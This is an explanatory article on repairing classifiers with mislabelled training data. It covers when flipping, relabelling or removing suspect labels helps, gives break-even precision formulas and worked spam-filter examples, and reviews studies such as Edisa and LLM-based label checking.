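# Relabelling or flipping suspect training data to improve a model, and when it does not help

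## What does it mean to repair a classifier by changing labels?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, assigns each email to one of two classes, spam or ham (legitimate mail). A learning algorithm works out the filter's rules from past emails, each labelled "spam" or "ham". An email together with its label is a datapoint. Some of the labels will be wrong, and the algorithm learns from those too. One way to try to repair the filter is to find the wrong labels, correct them, and build it again.

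A datapoint's given label is the one the dataset records, whether or not it is correct. Its true label, if it has one, is the label that careful experts would agree on. The noise rate is the share of datapoints whose given label is wrong.

Most classifiers give each class a number, called a confidence, and predict the class with the highest one (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025, *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*). A spam filter might give an email 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for ham. Training adjusts the filter's internal settings until its confidences fit the given labels as well as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the given label. If an email is labelled spam, the loss is about 0.1 when the filter gives spam 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives spam only 0.01. A clear ham message labelled spam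 therefore has a large effect on training, and a flexible enough model will eventually learn to predict the wrong label, which is called memorisation. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers for 40 passes over data that people had labelled badly, and the finished models predicted 99 to 100 percent of the wrong labels.

A good fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will do on new mail, so practitioners divide their data. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose things such as settings and cut-offs, and leave the test set untouched until the end. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tried to predict which of 870,514 apps would disappear from the store. In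 their experiments on flipped labels, they fitted the model on 348,248 apps, validated it on 261,111 and tested it on 261,155.

The simplest test score is accuracy, the share of test datapoints that the classifier gets right. Another is the AUC, which for a spam filter is the chance that a random spam message gets a higher spam score than a random ham message. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Both scores assume that the test labels are correct, but test labels can be wrong too. For this reason, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the term "risk" only when the labels are noise-free, and "disagreement rate" otherwise.

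### Where wrong labels come from

Some labels are wrong by accident. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that people asked to sort emails into spam and ham for research get 3 to 7 percent wrong. Typing and transfer errors add to these mistakes, and *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) cites estimates of around five percent for real-world databases.

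Other labels are wrong, or at least doubtful, because the item is ambiguous. The organisers of the TREC spam-filter competitions defined spam as unsolicited, unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by a sender with no current relationship to the recipient. Whether a shop's newsletter fits that definition depends on whether the recipient once signed up, which the message may not show. Doctors face the same problem when nobody can run the test that would settle a diagnosis. A few such items may have no true label.

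A proxy label may be accurate, but it records something other than what the classifier is supposed to learn. Many mail systems learn from the "report spam" button and treat every unreported message as ham, so spam that the recipient merely ignored is labelled ham. In the Google Play data, "removed" means that an app was in the store at one observation and gone at the next. A small game withdrawn by a developer who lost interest gets the same label as an app Google threw out for flooding users with advertisements, and a spam clone that Google has not yet caught counts as "stable". *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a program widely used in American health care that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting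 the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Proxies matter for repair because rechecking the records does not reveal them. Anyone who rechecked the store listings would confirm every "removed" label.

### Three kinds of noise

Label errors also differ in which examples they affect. The standard names for the patterns are "noisy completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", but authors use them differently, so it is clearer to describe the pattern directly. Frénay and Kabán use "not at random" for any error whose probability depends on the input, while Diochnos reserves it for errors that an adversary chooses.

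Random noise means that every label has the same chance of being wrong, as when a tired labeller hits the wrong key now and then. It is the mildest kind, and for two classes a little algebra shows why. Let η be the chance that a label is wrong and e the filter's real error rate. The filter disagrees with the given label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens on a share

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

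of the emails. With 20 percent wrong labels, a filter with a real error rate of 5 percent disagrees with 23 percent of the labels, and one with an error rate of 10 percent disagrees with 26 percent. Both look bad, but the better filter still looks better, and this holds whenever η is below one half. With enough data, an algorithm that picks the filter with the fewest disagreements will still pick a good one.

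Class-dependent noise means that the chance of a labelling error depends on the true class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) gives the example of a leopard, which people are more likely to mislabel as a jaguar than as a bathtub. Cormack and Kołcz found class-dependent noise in spam labels when they compared volunteers' labels for 80,476 emails with the careful labels of the TREC organisers. The volunteers had called 10.5 percent of the ham messages spam (3,596 of 34,208), but only 4.2 percent of the spam messages ham (1,939 of 46,268). When the rates differ like this, the reassuring algebra no longer holds, because the given labels hide one kind of mistake more than the other.

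Input-dependent noise means that the chance of a labelling error depends on the item. Newsletters, for example, are mislabelled more often than offers of miracle pills. Human errors tend to be of this kind, and they are hard to repair because they gather where a classifier is uncertain anyway. If they are consistent enough, the classifier learns them as a rule. Chibane and colleagues expect random slips to be easier to fix than errors on items that people find hard.

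### The repair loop

Most attempts at repair follow the same steps.

1. Train a classifier on the data with the given labels.
2. Rank the training datapoints by how likely their labels are to be wrong. Any method that does this is a detector. The simplest one sorts the datapoints by the classifier's confidence in the given label, lowest first. Because a model tends to agree with labels it has already fitted, careful versions split the data into parts and score each part with a model that they trained on the others.
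3. Choose a cut-off. The datapoints above it form the flagged set, and the share of them that really are wrong is the precision of the flagged set.
4. Change the flagged labels. With two classes this means flipping each label to the other class. With more classes somebody or something must supply the new label: a model, a vote, a person. The general word is relabelling. The cautious alternative is removal, which drops the flagged datapoints.
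5. Retrain on the changed data.
6. Test the old and the new classifier on the same held-out data.

The cut-off can greatly change how many apps are flagged. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran three detectors over their apps. All three flagged 7,598 apps, while 392,954, close to half of the data, were flagged by at least one.

Ten emails are enough to run the loop by hand. Suppose the filter uses only the number of sales words (such as "free" or "winner") per hundred words. It classifies an email by finding the four training emails with the closest counts. Its confidence that the email is spam is the share of those four labelled spam, and it predicts spam if that share is more than half. We score a training email by leaving it out and counting how many of its four nearest neighbours share its given label.

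| Sales words per 100 | Given label | True label | Neighbours with the same given label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ham | ham | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | spam | ham | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | ham | ham | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | ham | ham | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | ham | ham | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | spam | spam | 1 of 4 |
| 7 | spam | spam | 2 of 4 |
| 8 | ham | spam | 0 of 4 |
| 9 | spam | spam | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | spam | spam | 3 of 4 |

The noise rate is 20 percent. Suppose we test the filter on four emails with 3.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 sales words, where the first two are ham and the last two are spam. The filter classifies three correctly. It misclassifies the email with 6.5 sales words, whose nearest neighbours are labelled two spam and two ham. One of those two ham labels, on the email with 8 sales words, is wrong.

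The emails at 2 and 8 top the ranking, as neither has any neighbours that share its label. After those two labels are flipped and the filter is retrained, the email at 6.5 has three spam neighbours out of four, and the filter classifies all four test emails correctly. If the cut-off had included one more email, it would have been the one at 6, which is correctly labelled but sits near the border. Flipping it too would lower the precision of the flagged set from 100 to 67 percent and leave the neighbours of the email at 6.5 tied two to two, which would erase the whole gain. Finding how precise a flagged set must be for flipping to help requires a separate calculation.

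The example is also easy for the detector because both errors lie well away from the border. If the only wrong label had been a "ham" at 6, a small example of input-dependent noise, that email and the correctly labelled one at 7 would have tied for the fewest supporting neighbours, with two each, and no cut-off could have separated them.

### Flipping labels and flipping predictions

"Flipping" can also mean changing a classifier's predictions instead of its training labels. In this version, the ten training labels, errors included, and the filter stay the same. The filter classifies the four test emails, and we then look for the prediction most likely to be wrong. Three of the predictions have the support of three neighbours out of four, while the prediction for the email at 6.5 has the support of two. Changing that prediction from ham to spam again raises the score from three to four.

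Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, do this with language classifiers. Their detector, Edisa, groups labelled validation datapoints that have similar content and on which a trained model makes similar errors. It then assigns new, unlabelled datapoints to these groups. If the model was often wrong on a group, they flip its predictions for the new datapoints in that group. With more than two classes, they switch low-confidence predictions to the most common true label in that group. The model's parameters never change. Their "efficacy" is the precision of the flagged set, except that "wrong" here describes the model's prediction.

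Results for flipping labels don't support flipping predictions, or vice versa, even though the two operations share a name, a ranking step and sometimes a detector. When a classifier and a label disagree, either may be wrong. Flipping the label makes sense only if the classifier is right, and flipping the prediction only if it is wrong. Both cases occur in the training emails. The neighbours of the email at 2 are all labelled ham, and that email is in fact ham, so its label needs changing. Three of the four neighbours of the email at 6 are also labelled ham, but that email is spam, so its label should stay and the prediction should be flipped.

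Flipping a prediction and flipping a training label also affect the test score differently. With two classes, each flipped prediction raises or lowers the number of correct answers by exactly one. A flipped training label affects the score only through retraining, and it may change many predictions or none. Correcting a wrong label helps little if that label had barely affected the classifier.

### Checking repairs against known errors

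Using classifiers to screen training data goes back at least to Brodley and Friedl's *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They trained several learning algorithms on part of the data and used the resulting classifiers to predict labels for the rest. They treated a datapoint as suspect if most of the classifiers, or all of them in a stricter version, predicted a different label from the one it had. Removing the suspect datapoints improved accuracy on five datasets at noise levels of up to 30 percent. These results don't show that flipping the labels would also help, because wrongly removing a datapoint only loses a good example, while wrongly flipping its label also adds a bad one.

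Like most researchers then and since, Brodley and Friedl planted wrong labels in their data so that they would know which ones were wrong. Planted errors are usually random or class-dependent, which may make a detector look better than it is. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human errors instead. They paid three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, includes both the human labels and the original ones, so anyone can check a flagged set against known errors. The noise rate is about 18 percent for a single worker's labels and 9 percent for a majority vote of the three. A third version, "worst", uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, and its noise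 rate is 40 percent. This version is a useful stress test, though no labelling project would combine its labels that way. Wei and colleagues also found that the errors depend on the image, as one would expect when some images are harder to recognise than others.

The original CIFAR-10 labels, which serve as the answer key, also contain errors. Chibane and colleagues count CIFAR-10 among the popular datasets with labelling problems, and the CIFAR-10N statistics also suggest mistakes. At least one worker disagreed with the original label on 40.21 percent of the images, while the three workers disagreed among themselves on only 39.73 percent. The difference is about 240 images on which all three workers chose the same label and it differed from the original. The workers may well have been right about some of those.

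## How accurate must a detector be before flipping helps?

Suppose a detector flags n datapoints with precision P, so that nP of the flagged labels are wrong and n(1 − P) are right. Changing a right label makes it wrong, and changing a wrong label helps only if the new label is the true one. Let a be the fraction of the flagged wrong labels that are changed to the true label. With two classes, a equals 1, because an email that isn't spam must be ham. With more classes, a is usually smaller. For example, a relabeller may see that a photo of a truck is wrongly labelled "ship" and still change the label to "car".

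### The break-even point for flipping

Relabelling the flagged set corrects nPa labels and spoils n(1 − P). The number of wrong labels therefore falls by

n(Pa − (1 − P)),

which is positive only if

P > 1/(1 + a).

With two classes, flipping helps only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. One audit of published test sets found that 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong, just above this threshold. With more classes the threshold is higher, because the replacement label can also be wrong. Li and colleagues' detector proposed the true class for a median of 73 percent of the wrong labels, which gives a threshold of 58 percent. Depending on the dataset and model, it proposed the true class for 39 to 93 percent of the wrong labels, so the threshold ranged from 72 down to 52 percent.

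In this example, 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 1,000 labels. The table shows how many labels are wrong after each repair.

| Precision | Flip (two classes, a = 1) | Relabel (a = 0.73) | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 443 of 10,000 (4.4%) | 100 of 9,000 (1.1%) |
| 0.6 | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | 962 of 10,000 (9.6%) | 400 of 9,000 (4.4%) |
| 0.4 | 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) | 1,308 of 10,000 (13.1%) | 600 of 9,000 (6.7%) |

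At a precision of 0.6, flipping 1,000 labels in a two-class dataset removes a net 200 errors. With a = 0.73, it removes only 38. At a precision of 0.4, flipping adds errors in both cases. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) found that this can happen in practice, as SIDYP, one of the automatic correction methods it tests, sometimes raised the error rate.

Flipping the whole flagged set can be a mistake even if its average precision is above the level at which flipping starts to help. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 wrong labels and the detector flags 1,000 datapoints, with a precision of 0.9 in the top-ranked 500 and 0.3 in the rest. The average precision is 0.6, but flipping all the flagged labels leaves 800 wrong labels, while flipping only the top 500 leaves 600. The cut-off belongs where the precision of the next few datapoints drops below the level needed, which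 usually happens well before the average does.

Sometimes a detector flags every datapoint where a model disagrees with the given label. Flipping all of them replaces the given labels with the model's predictions, so the new noise rate is the model's error rate on that data. With two classes, this lowers the noise rate only if the model makes fewer mistakes than the labellers did. If people mislabel 5 percent of emails and a spam filter misclassifies 10 percent, flipping every disagreement raises the noise rate from 5 to 10 percent, although the filter's most confident disagreements may still be worth acting on. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves, for random noise only, that retraining a model on its own predicted labels can make it more accurate.

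The calculation also changes if a person checks every flagged item. A careful checker leaves correct labels alone, so the noise rate falls at any precision P above zero, and P affects only how much time the checker spends on labels that were already correct. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) scores detectors as if every mislabelled item they catch eventually gets its true label, though it acknowledges that real relabelling can miss errors or add new ones. A detector can therefore do well on such a benchmark and still be too imprecise for automatic flipping.

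### The bar for removal

Removal needs much less precision. If W of N labels are wrong, dropping the flagged set leaves W − nP wrong labels among N − n, and a line of algebra shows that this share is below W/N whenever

P > W/N.

Removing the flagged examples lowers the noise rate if a larger share of them is mislabelled than of the dataset as a whole. In the example, removal needs a precision above 0.1, while flipping needs one above 0.5. At a precision of 0.4, flipping raises the noise rate to 12 percent and removal lowers it to 6.7 percent.

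The noise rate alone makes removal look better than it is, though, because it ignores the lost data. At a precision of 0.4, removal discards 600 good datapoints along with 400 bad ones. A rough correction is possible if the noise is random. A noise rate of η then shrinks the measured gap between a better and a worse classifier by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of datapoints needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so N noisy labels are worth about N(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

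By this rule, the untouched 10,000 labels in the example are equivalent to 6,400 clean ones. At a precision of 0.6, flipping raises that to about 7,060 and removal to about 7,470. At 0.9, flipping gives about 9,220 and removal about 8,600. The two are equal at a precision of about 0.73, and removal helps only above about 0.3, not 0.1. These figures assume that the remaining errors are random, which is rarely true after a repair, but they explain why flipping beats removal only when the detector is good.

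Li and colleagues tested removal with a good detector. About 94 percent of the images it flagged had wrong labels. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, so the gain came from the choice of images. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels* also reports good results for keeping only the datapoints whose given label matches the model's prediction, but its theory doesn't cover this form of removal.

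### Fewer wrong labels, but not always a better model

The formulas above treat all errors as equally harmful, but flipping can lower the noise rate while making the remaining errors worse. Suppose a spam dataset has 1,000 random errors, and a detector flags 600 of them plus 400 newsletters that people signed up for and that were correctly labelled ham. Flipping the flagged labels cuts the noise rate from 10 to 8 percent. But the random errors mostly cancelled out, whereas the 400 new errors all label newsletters as spam, so the retrained filter may well learn that newsletters are spam. Flipping tends to have this effect because the new errors come from the detector's own mistakes.

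The errors a detector misses are not a random sample either. On a 100-class dataset with human labels, Li and colleagues' detector caught 54 percent of the errors that confused unrelated classes, but only 28 percent of those that confused classes in the same family. Confusions between similar classes therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors than of the original ones.

Correctly labelled examples that get flagged are often hard cases the model needs, and Dobles Montalvan and colleagues suspect that removing such apps hurt their model more than the noise did. Models also tolerate some noise. With plenty of data and random errors, reducing label errors from 10 to 8 percent may not visibly change a test score, so retraining is the only way to find out whether a repair helped.

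### A test with language models as the detector

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, compared flipping with removal on data where they could also estimate the precision of the flags. The task was factual consistency, or judging whether a short text agrees with a source text. They used four datasets whose examples are labelled consistent or inconsistent: MNBM (news summaries), BEGIN (replies in a dialogue), VitaminC (claims to check against Wikipedia) and PAWS (paraphrases).

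The detector was an ensemble of two large language models, GPT-4 and PaLM2. Each model classified every item with four differently worded prompts, answering 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. Nahum and colleagues averaged the probability given to each answer across the eight results, then took the class with the higher average as the ensemble's label and that average as its confidence. They flagged a datapoint if the ensemble contradicted the given label with a confidence above a chosen threshold. In one item from BEGIN, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply was "She is the nominee in 2016." The given label was "inconsistent", but the ensemble chose "consistent" with a confidence of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the ensemble.

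The experts, two of the paper's authors, checked 160 test items per dataset and relabelled those where the ensemble disagreed with the given label, without seeing either label. They agreed with each other on only 76 percent of the items at first and on 93 percent after discussion, so some items were hard even for careful readers. Nobody checked the items where the ensemble agreed with the given label, so the error rates below are probably a little low. The precision and the last column follow from the two measured rates.

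| Dataset | Ensemble disagrees with given label | Given label wrong | Precision if every disagreement is flagged | Labels wrong after flipping them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 0.43 | 22.5% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 0.62 | 13.2% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 0.46 | 9.4% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 0.28 | 16.3% |

Flipping every label the ensemble disagreed with would have improved only BEGIN, and in PAWS it would have more than doubled the number of wrong labels. But precision rose with the ensemble's confidence. When it was more than 95 percent confident, over two thirds of the labels it contradicted were wrong, which is well above the half needed for flipping to help.

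Nahum and colleagues took the remaining items, at most 840 per dataset, and either flipped or removed the flagged ones. They then trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on this data and, separately, a version of DeBERTa already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. As a control, they flipped or removed the same number of random items. They averaged every result over five runs. The published version of the paper (2025) gives confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, which apparently flagged about 26, 17, 13 and 9 percent of the data.

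The AUC rose with the threshold for both flipping and removal. At high thresholds, both clearly beat training on the untouched data, with AUCs of roughly 0.90 to 0.94 and gains of up to 4 percent. Flipping beat removal at high confidence but did more damage than removal in the random controls.

The break-even formulas explain the results of the random controls. The precision of a random set equals the noise rate, which averaged about 13 percent over the four test sets. Removing a random set leaves that rate unchanged and loses only some data. Flipping a random 26 percent of the labels would raise it to about 32 percent, and flipping a random 9 percent would raise it to about 20 percent. This is why the damage shrank at higher thresholds, where the control flipped fewer labels. The random flips also tested whether the gains came from label noise itself, since some researchers argue that a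 little noise makes a model more robust. If that were the cause, random flipping should have helped too.

It is harder to explain why flipping beat removal. If two thirds of the labels flagged at the 0.95 threshold were wrong, flipping them cut the noise rate from 13 to about 10 percent, while removing them cut it to about 8, yet flipping gave the better model. Nahum and colleagues suggest that flipping did better because it kept all the data, which is plausible for training sets this small. The rule of thumb for lost data implies that flipping matches removal here when about 70 percent of flagged labels are wrong, so the rule alone would have predicted similar results.

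### Later tests on search data

Nahum and colleagues' result dates from 2024, and its detector used language models that are now several generations old. Newer models should flag with higher precision, but that doesn't change the precision needed for flipping to help. Two later studies compared removing with relabelling suspect examples in the training data for search engines.

A search model of this kind learns from queries, each paired with a passage that answers it and several "hard negatives", which look similar but supposedly don't answer it. Nobody has checked most of the negatives, and some of them do answer the query. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini screen the negatives and the stronger GPT-4o recheck the suspects. They then tried three repairs: dropping the whole query, dropping only the flagged passages, and relabelling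 the flagged passages as answers. The scores below, averaged over 16 test collections, run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model ranks relevant passages in its top ten results.

| Search model | Untouched | Drop whole query | Drop flagged passages | Relabel flagged passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.508 | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.504 | not tested | 0.502 | 0.518 |

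Relabelling performed best for both models by small margins, even though the flags were far from perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on 670 passages was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, GPT-4o labelled an article on the magazine *Food & Wine* as answering a question about which of two other magazines was about food. One likely reason relabelling still did best is that the two classes were so unequal in size. In the largest dataset, a query had on average 1.1 answers and 25 negatives, so a new answer was worth far more than a lost negative. The break-even formulas don't account for this because they treat all labels as equally valuable.

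Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined the two repairs in *ARHN*. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to extract the part of each passage that answered the query, if any, and to rank the extracts. They relabelled a negative as an answer if it ranked above the original answer, and removed it if it contained some answer but ranked lower. With E5 as the search model, the combination scored 0.521, against 0.511 for relabelling alone, 0.510 for removal alone and 0.508 for the untouched data. This fits the idea of setting a separate threshold for each part of the ranking, flipping the clearest errors and removing the doubtful ones. With a second search model the combination was again the best, but by less (0.554, against 0.551 for relabelling alone and 0.546 for the untouched data).

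When the weaker Qwen3-8B chose the labels instead of Qwen3-32B, the same repair produced a score of only 0.501, lower than with the untouched data. Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 of every ten negatives and removed another 3.9, while Qwen3-32B relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2. Yet their agreement with human judges differed only modestly, at 0.31 for Qwen3-8B and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B.

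## Does flipping a trained model's predictions improve its accuracy?

With two classes, flipping predictions, like flipping labels, helps only if more than half of the flagged ones are wrong. If a detector flags n of N predictions with precision P, accuracy changes by

n(2P − 1)/N.

A useful spam filter is right most of the time, so flipping its predictions improves accuracy only on emails that it gets wrong more than half the time. The detector has to find those emails without seeing their labels.

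### Why low confidence is not enough

Flipping a two-class model's least confident predictions does not improve its accuracy if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, if a calibrated filter gives a group of emails a spam probability of 0.7, 70 percent of them are spam.

Among emails that a calibrated filter gives the same spam probability p, a share p are spam. If p is at least one half, the filter predicts spam and is wrong on a share 1 − p of them. If p is below one half, it predicts ham and is wrong on a share p. Its error rate e is therefore at most one half, and flipping the whole group changes the error rate to 1 − e, which is no better. A rule that looks only at confidence can only flip some of these groups, or random parts of them, so on average it cannot raise accuracy. Flipping leaves average accuracy unchanged only on emails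 where p is exactly one half.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the general form of this result, which goes back to Foster and Vohra (1998). A predictor is calibrated if and only if no remapping of its predictions would improve any decision that relies on them.

Real classifiers are rarely calibrated, so flipping some predictions can improve accuracy, but only where the predicted probability and the real frequency lie on opposite sides of one half. Overconfidence alone isn't enough. If a filter gives a spam probability of 0.95 to emails that are spam 70 percent of the time, it is badly calibrated, but flipping its predictions would still lower accuracy. Hartline and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a forecaster gives a 50.01 percent chance of rain on half of the days, when it never rains, and 49.99 percent on the other half, when it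 always does. These forecasts are almost identical to those of a calibrated forecaster who gives 50 percent every day. Yet anyone who takes an umbrella when the chance is above one half is wrong every day, and flipping the forecasts would make them right every day.

If a model gives a group of emails spam probability p, but the actual share of spam is q, on the other side of one half, flipping the group's predictions raises accuracy on that group by |1 − 2q|. This is at most 2|p − q|. Flipping by confidence can therefore raise overall accuracy by at most twice the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. If that error is two percentage points, the gain is at most four.

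A model can also be calibrated overall but wrong about particular kinds of input. Suppose the filter gives 100 emails a spam probability of 0.6, and 60 of them are spam. Fifty of the 100 are newsletters, and only 15 of those are spam, compared with 45 of the other 50. Flipping the predictions for newsletters raises the number of correct predictions from 60 to 80. You can't find these errors from confidence alone, because all 100 emails have the same confidence. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) defines a stricter condition, multicalibration, which is calibration within every group in a chosen collection. If a model meets it exactly, flipping its predictions for any of those groups, at any level of confidence, won't improve accuracy.

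To find where the model is miscalibrated, a detector needs labelled examples that the model did not train on.

### How Edisa looks for weak spots

Edisa, a detector from Hua and colleagues, searches for weak slices. A slice is any group of datapoints that share a trait. In one slice from a test of grammatical judgement, a model accepted several sentences with misplaced prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies."

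1. Run the trained classifier on a validation set with known labels.
2. Describe each validation datapoint by three lists of numbers. Z is its embedding, the classifier's internal representation of the text, compressed to 128 numbers. C is the list of confidences, one per class. E is the error distance, Y − C, where Y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. If the classifier gives an ungrammatical sentence 0.8 for "grammatical" and 0.2 for "ungrammatical", E is −0.8 and +0.8.
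3. Assume that every datapoint comes from one of 128 slices. Each slice S has a size, P(S), and its own bell-shaped distribution for each of Z, E and C. The joint likelihood of a datapoint d and a slice S is

   L(d, S) = P(S) · P(Z | S)^γ · P(E | S)^λ · P(C | S)^μ.

The exponents are weights, so a term with a smaller exponent counts for less. Hua and colleagues used γ = 0.15, λ = 0.1 and μ = 1 to find error-prone datapoints. The method sums L over the slices for each validation datapoint, takes the logarithm, and fits the slices by maximising the total of these logarithms over all validation datapoints. It does this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which slice each datapoint belongs to and re-estimating each slice's distributions. It then puts each datapoint in its most likely slice and marks a slice as an error slice if the classifier's accuracy on it falls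 below a threshold. A new datapoint has no true label, so E is unknown. The method therefore sums the E term over all possible classes, finds the most likely slice, and flags the prediction if that slice is an error slice.

The flips then go one by one, starting with the datapoints most likely to belong to an error slice.

Hua and colleagues compared Edisa with DOMINO, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed to show people which kinds of image or medical recording a model gets wrong. Their example was a model for detecting collapsed lungs that relies on the chest drain doctors insert as treatment, and so fails on patients who don't have one yet. DOMINO fits a similar mixture of slices, but it uses the true and predicted classes without the classifier's confidences. In 1,235 test settings with a known weak slice, it found the slice in 36 percent, 12 percentage points more than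 earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not test it for flipping predictions.

### How precise the flags were

The test covered nine text datasets and three language models from 2018 to 2020 (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). Six of the datasets were standard: CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?), QQP (do two questions mean the same thing?), SST-2 and SST-5 (sentiment, in two and five classes) and MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, in three classes). The other three contained online comments from the Jigsaw collection, with a focus on gender, race or religion, and the models classified each comment as toxic or not.

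The table gives the precision of the flagged predictions, averaged over the nine datasets. For the confidence column, Hua and colleagues flagged the same number of predictions as Edisa did, choosing the least confident ones. The random column is in effect the model's error rate.

| Model | Edisa | DOMINO | Lowest confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
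| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 54.1% | 37.7% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

(For ELECTRA, the paper's own summary row has 51.2 percent for Edisa and 47.3 for lowest confidence, but the nine individual results average to the figures above.)

Edisa beat the confidence baseline for all three models. The baseline was close to one half each time, about as expected from the proof, since a roughly calibrated two-class model gets just under half of its least confident predictions wrong.

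On QNLI with BERT, most of Edisa's advantage came from finding bands of confidence in which BERT was wrong more often than not, rather than from recognising kinds of text. A version of Edisa that used only the confidences reached 57.8 percent precision, compared with 60.1 percent for the full version and 53 to 54 percent for picking the predictions with the lowest confidence. The embeddings mattered much more on CoLA, where precision was only 44.9 percent without the embeddings and error distances.

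### A worked case: 38 sentences

Flipping some of BERT's predictions on CoLA improved its accuracy only slightly. BERT misjudged about 228 of the 1,043 test sentences. Edisa flagged 38 predictions with a precision of 63.16 percent, so 24 were wrong and 14 were right. Flipping all 38 should gain ten correct answers, or 0.96 points of accuracy. Hua and colleagues report a gain of 0.86 points, or nine sentences, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.

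Of the 38 least confident predictions, 21 (55.26 percent) were wrong and 17 were right. Flipping all 38 should gain a net four sentences, or 0.38 points. Edisa's lead is thus six sentences, or 0.58 points, which exactly matches the lead in the paper.

Six sentences is weak evidence, because the net gain from 38 flips varies by about six sentences either way through chance alone, even if each flip really has a 63 percent chance of being right. Hua and colleagues also tuned Edisa's settings on CoLA with BERT, using held-out data, and the result depended heavily on those settings. Precision fell to 50 percent when the weight on the embedding was raised from 0.15 to 0.2, to 46 percent when the weight was lowered to 0.05, and to 44 percent when the embedding was compressed to 64 numbers instead of 128. On the larger QNLI test set, precision stayed at 59 to 63 percent under the same three changes,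 so Edisa is more stable with more data.

On QQP, Edisa flagged 1,728 of BERT's predictions, but barely more than half of them were wrong. Flipping them all corrected 889 predictions and made 839 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 50 correct answers, or 0.12 percentage points of accuracy.

### Where the average gain came from

Flipping the predictions Edisa flagged gained an average of 2.80 points for BERT and 2.92 for RoBERTa over the nine datasets, but lost 0.21 for ELECTRA. The results varied widely across datasets.

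| Change in accuracy (points) | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, gender | +9.64 | +10.67 | −4.17 |
| Jigsaw, race | +11.66 | +13.48 | −1.02 |
| Jigsaw, religion | +1.45 | −0.57 | +2.86 |
| Average of the six other datasets | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.07 |
| Average of the six others with DOMINO's flags | −1.02 | −1.27 | −0.67 |

Almost all of the gain came from BERT and RoBERTa on two toxicity datasets, where both models were very weak. On this two-class task, BERT misclassified 43 percent of the gender comments and 40 percent of the race comments, and RoBERTa misclassified 45 and 42 percent. ELECTRA misclassified only 12 and 16 percent, and flipping hurt its performance.

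The large gains from flipping are less impressive beside ELECTRA's results. After flipping, BERT was right on about 66 percent of the gender comments and 72 percent of the race comments, while ELECTRA was right on 88 and 84 percent without flipping. Replacing BERT with ELECTRA would have improved accuracy two to three times as much as flipping BERT's predictions. Hua and colleagues trained all three models with the same settings, which seem to have suited BERT and RoBERTa badly, since both also got more than a third of MNLI wrong while ELECTRA got 13 percent wrong. Flipping probably recovered part of the accuracy that better training would have provided.

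As expected from the proof, the confidence baseline, which flips the least confident predictions, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These figures come from subtracting Edisa's reported lead over the baseline from Edisa's gain.

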